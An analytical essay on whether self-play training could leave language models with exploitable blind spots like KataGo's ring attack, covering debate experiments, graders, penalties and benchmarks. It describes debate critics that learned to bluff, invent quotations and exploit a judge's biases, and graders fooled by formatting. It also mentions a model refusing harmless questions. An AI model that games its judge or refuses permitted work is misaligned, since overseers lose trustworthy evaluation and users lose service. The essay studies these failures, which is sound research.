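A wrong answer can win a debate if the critic finds the error but fails to convince the judge, which is a flaw in the judge. It can also win if the critic misses the error, because then even an excellent judge is never shown it. Only this second weakness would correspond to KataGo's, and only if self-play created it.

The training experiments mostly show flaws in the judge. It favoured long critiques and accepted invented quotations as real and solutions containing fake verdicts as correct. These errors are systematic, and a debater can trigger them at will. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does, because the same trick works on almost any problem. But the judge was not trained in the debates, so self-play exposed weaknesses that the judge already had.

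To test what a critic could learn, Kenton and colleagues also froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It could therefore learn to recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept.

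The solver and critic could still both miss the same errors. The two-turn solver's final accuracy remained below that of the run with known answers, and nobody has worked out how much of the difference comes from shared errors and how much from an unreliable judge. If shared errors contribute, many probably existed before debate training, since *Verification Mirage* found that models favour their own mistakes without it.

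Self-play clearly did add some habits, such as bluffing and refusing to concede. A critic that invents a quotation has learned what earns reward, but it may still judge the solution correctly.

These studies don't show whether self-play created a blind spot. None reports taking the wrong answers that a trained critic let pass and showing them to the critic from before debate training, or to an equally strong critic from another developer. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training and found no clear sign of cycling. But every player came from the same run, as in OpenAI's similar check on GPT-Red, so the matches could not replace a best-response test.

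## Broad pretraining and open-ended language: do they break the comparison?

KataGo's weakness became widely known in early 2023, and people soon disagreed about how far the lesson extended. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the original attack paper, and his colleagues thought it extended broadly. KataGo is superhuman and still falls to a trick that an amateur can learn, so they concluded that greater capability does not by itself make a system robust. Timbers and colleagues had also beaten a copy of AlphaZero in what looked like a different way, which suggested to Gleave's group that the fault lay in AlphaZero's approach itself. The group also warned that if one AI system scores another during training and has blind spots, the other will learn to exploit them.

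In online discussions of the result, one commenter suspected that KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. The same person doubted that the two exploits were different kinds of evidence, because the AlphaZero one sounded like the passing exploit, which was easy to fix. Nobody has settled that doubt. Another commenter considered the result a curiosity and expected more training to solve the problem soon. Later experiments by Tseng and colleagues went against both the suspicion about convolutional networks and the prediction about training, since a transformer and the repaired networks of 2024 also lost.

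One reply to the optimists has also held up well. If developers fix the known weakness and no other appears, that may be because hardly anyone is looking. Gleave's account of how his team found the ring attack supports this. They considered cancelling the training run because the attacker was making no progress, and continued only because some computers were idle. The attacker started to win a few days later.

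One strong amateur Go player hesitated to apply the result to other AI systems but saw a similar pattern in language models, which often learn something that works most of the time without really understanding it. A person who loses this way once or twice will try to work out why, but a model can fall for the same trick indefinitely. Others replied that people might look just as exploitable if an attacker could play a professional millions of times and erase their memory after each game.

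### What researchers expect from self-play for language

Prominent researchers have since talked more about what self-play can teach a language model than about what it might leave out. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that self-play was an extremely powerful idea that nobody had yet applied to language models. He expected that to change, and suggested that one model could write harder and harder problems for another. Absolute Zero and R-Zero already did roughly this, so he was probably unaware of them or unconvinced by their results.

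A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more sceptical. He told Patel that self-play had interested him because it creates models from computation, without data. But he considered contests between agents too narrow, good mainly for negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills. He thought the idea had survived in other forms, such as debate and judges rewarded for finding mistakes. SPIRAL's results count somewhat against his view that such contests are too narrow, because its models improved at mathematics after practising only games. However, models that were already post-trained gained little.

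David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, argued in 2025 that human knowledge constrains language models, and has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn for themselves (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). In a spring 2026 announcement by NVIDIA, a partner of the company, he said that discovering new knowledge requires systems that learn from experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for one of the company's investors, promise a system with no pretraining and no imitation of people.

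Such a system would lack the main feature that might protect language models from blind spots like KataGo's. It would also lack the human examples that AlphaStar needed in StarCraft. People at Silver's company know that history well, since by September 2026 it had hired three of his AlphaStar colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

Some advocates of learning from experience distrust training data that AI systems make for themselves. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two reinforcement learning researchers call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, they argue, the world is far more complex than any simulator. In effect, they are claiming that such data will always cover a narrow range of situations.

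### What a pretrained model already knows

Pretraining gives a language model some knowledge of situations that never come up in its self-play. The human data behind AlphaGo consisted only of moves, whereas a language model can also read the rule for capturing stones, books that explain it to beginners and articles about the ring attack. The model therefore doesn't need self-play to discover concepts that people have already explained in writing.

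Developers can also correct a language model by describing a known weakness in its instructions, whereas KataGo has to train on examples.

However, a model that has read a rule may still fail to apply it, as Qwen3-30B did when playing Exploding Kittens. Pretraining text can also encourage a brittle concept. If a riddle almost always appears in the same form, recalling the usual answer works as well as reasoning it out. Only an altered version would show whether the model had learned to recall the answer or to reason.

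### Why broad knowledge can produce narrow exercises

In self-play, the model practises on the problems it writes, which may cover much less than it knows. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without any examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an estimate of the number of distinct types of question.

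A thousand questions from DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 for variety and a thousand from GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A reference set of just 175 tasks written by people scored 20.0, so the models' questions were less varied even though the models had read a large part of the internet. These models had not yet started self-play, which narrowed the questions further in R-Zero.

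Giving the models outside examples helped. Yu and colleagues tried four ways of starting from the human-written tasks, and all four shifted the models' questions towards the topics of those tasks. The best method drew on the whole set and reached a variety score of 29.1, higher than that of the set itself. Two others stayed close to the set's variety. Pretraining therefore seems to supply plenty of material, but a model needs some outside prompting to use it. Even more varied questions may not include the ones the model gets wrong.

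The models' unprompted questions also differed markedly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining. But Sutskever told Patel that pretrained models are nearly all alike because they learn from the same data, and that differences emerge in later training. The experiment doesn't show which view is right, because it used finished models that had been through both stages.

### What the penalty for leaving the starting model protects

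Many developers add a penalty to reinforcement learning when the model moves away from its starting point, much like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play. The formula for this penalty shows why it doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

For a prompt x, let D(x) be the same divergence as in the Diplodocus penalty, here between the model in training and the starting model. It is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. If d(x) is how often x comes up in training, the whole penalty is

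λ × the sum, over all x, of d(x) × D(x).

This has the same form as the average loss defined at the start. A prompt that never comes up has d(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the average, however much the model's answers to it have changed. In self-play, the model's own behaviour largely determines which prompts come up.

In an invented example, one training prompt in a million is of a certain type. The starting model answers these prompts correctly 90% of the time, and the trained model does so 1% of the time. In both cases, the remaining probability is on a single wrong answer. D is then about 2.2 on these prompts, but they add only 2.2 millionths to the sum. A tiny change on every other prompt, with D equal to 0.01, would add about 4,500 times as much. In practice, the developer estimates the sum from a sample. A run with 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of this type,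 in which case the measured penalty for ruining those answers would be zero.

Even on prompts that do come up, the formula also penalizes the loss of a rare answer much less than it penalizes making a rare answer common. Suppose the starting model responds to an ambiguous question by asking what the user means 1% of the time. If training removes this response and leaves the others in proportion, D is only about 0.01. But if the new model gives an answer half the time that the starting model gave once in 10,000 attempts, D is about 3.9. The penalties differ this much because the formula weights each answer by how often the new model gives it.

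Training won't necessarily damage the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training set. The same network handles all prompts, so keeping its answers steady on the training prompts probably limits how far its other answers can drift. Developers could also calculate D on a separate, fixed set of prompts, which would protect the behaviour that set covers. But a small penalty measured during self-play is not evidence that the model has kept all its pretrained knowledge.

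### Whether reinforcement learning keeps what pretraining gave

Recent results suggest that reinforcement learning preserves most of a model's average ability but narrows the range of its answers. Chae and colleagues' results with Absolute Zero fit this pattern. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general ability when it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

The benefits can also run out quickly when a model supplies its own answers. Yu and colleagues report on two mathematics models that were repeatedly trained on their own answers as if those were correct. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse, probably because wrong answers accumulated.

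All of these are average scores, so they could miss a severe loss on a rare type of input. In games, self-play can erode a specific skill. The Diplomacy agent DNVI, for example, got worse at predicting human moves. To test a language model for a similar loss, researchers would need to give it prompts far from its self-play exercises and compare its answers before and after training.

### How open-ended input helps an attacker

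Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to either a Go engine or a language model. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a user can type anything, but the possibilities in Go multiply with each move. An attacker who makes 40 moves, with up to 361 choices each time, has up to about 10^102 possible sequences. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor reason to think that language leaves far more untested.

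A more important difference is how easily an attacker can reach a weak point. The ring attack takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo replies to each one. If it defended the ring at any point before the end, the attack would fail. A language model's user can describe an entire situation in a single message, including documents, rules and earlier events that never happened. A Go attacker can influence d′(s), the frequency of each situation s, only through legal moves, but a user can often choose s directly.

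A Go network that learned the true capture rule could apply it to a ring of any shape, but language has no equally compact rule for deciding what a user wants, which instructions have authority, or whether advice is good. A self-play designer therefore has to decide which situations to include, and the model can't infer the rest from the rules of a game.

### Why open-ended answers are harder to grade

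When answers are open-ended, superficial features can also mislead the grader. Yu and colleagues collected 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might make a worse answer look better. They tested whether nine models, including two built for grading, could pick the better answer with and without a written list of criteria.

| Grader | Correct choices without criteria | Correct choices with criteria |
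|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 37% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |

The first two graders did worse than the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. On the 50 formatting examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right only 28% of the time. A model trained against this grader could earn more reward by improving its layout than by improving its answers. Criteria helped every grader, but even the best chose wrongly in about one case in six. Writing good criteria for an open-ended task is also harder than checking a program's output. Yu and colleagues found that most self-play research has stayed with tasks that a program or fixed rule can check.

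This problem came up in the 2023 discussions. One commenter argued that an exploitable grader mainly makes training less efficient, because people can correct each exploit once the model starts using it. Gleave largely agreed for ordinary training with human feedback. But he thought people couldn't make those corrections on tasks too complex for them to judge, which are the tasks debate aims to address.

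### Easy questions that models still fail

Errors on easy questions can look like blind spots from self-play when they have another cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) indicates how common such errors are in leading models. The benchmark has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reordering a list. People tried one question from each group and answered 91% correctly, typically in about a minute.

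The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, so they make fewer mistakes than one person working alone. But they make different mistakes from people. Reading text in images and counting objects were among the easiest tasks for people but among those the models got wrong most often. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest.

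Some of the models' errors are very consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right (four attempts at each of four variants) in 92% of groups. If its errors were random, it would have done so in about 70%. The difference arises because it answers most questions correctly every time and a few wrongly almost every time. On about 2% of the questions, it usually gets all four attempts wrong.

These failures meet some of the conditions for a blind spot, since the questions are easy for people and anyone can ask them. It is less clear that they form a recognisable class. Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail its close variants, and most groups of variants with any failure had just one troublesome question. Across all the models, though, the wrong answers have common themes, and about 73% involved misreading an image, often by miscounting or misjudging a direction.

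In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, missing a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. Giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle is a good example of the brittle concept described above, but familiar wording in the pretraining text explains it more naturally than self-play does.

The results don't show that self-play caused the failures. Kelly and colleagues tested finished commercial models, so they could not separate the effects of different training stages. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in another visual benchmark. When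 at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Shared pretraining data could explain this, as Sutskever's remarks suggest, and so could similar ways of processing images.

A researcher who finds that a self-play model fails an easy question therefore needs to check whether models without self-play fail it too. High scores on this benchmark are also limited evidence of robustness. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one error in a panel of models from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, and most of the models they then tested were newer. A new search for questions the newer models get wrong might find many more, just as retrained attackers found new ways to beat later versions of KataGo.

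### Asking, declining and reasoning for longer

KataGo has to move, pass or resign, but a language model can avoid a mistake by asking for clarification, expressing doubt or declining to answer. These options help only if the model uses them when it is likely to be wrong.

On *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Models declined to commit themselves in only 4% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often models expressed doubt in correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful warning of error. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused some of these harmless questions, which lowered the share of groups it answered perfectly from 67.4% to 63.0%.

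A model can also reason for longer before it answers. Kelly and colleagues tested this by changing the models' reasoning settings. The table shows the share of groups in which all 16 answers were correct.

| Model and tasks | Less reasoning | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all tasks | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, all tasks | 8.0% (none) | 44.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, all tasks | 63.1% | 80.5% |
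| Gemini 4 Carbon, mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

More reasoning made these models much more reliable overall, but the effect varied widely between them. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a small amount of reasoning provided 78% of the gain. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at its low setting, and two of the Gemini 4 models showed no clear difference. In 42 of the 132 cases where a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, it worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer. Most of those slips came from the smallest models.

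Longer reasoning almost eliminated Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on symbolic tasks, where a model can write down each step and check it, but raised its score on visual tasks by only three points. If the model has miscounted the mugs in a picture, further reasoning may build on the wrong number. KataGo's search had a similar limitation because it relied on the same network that misjudged the ring of stones.

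These tests measure reliability on fixed questions, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model. Such an attacker can look for inputs on which longer reasoning doesn't help. In Go, the ring attack still worked against very deep search. To find out whether reasoning protects language models any better, researchers would have to train a new attacker against the same model at each reasoning setting. A sensible attacker of Gemini 4 Carbon would probably start with images.
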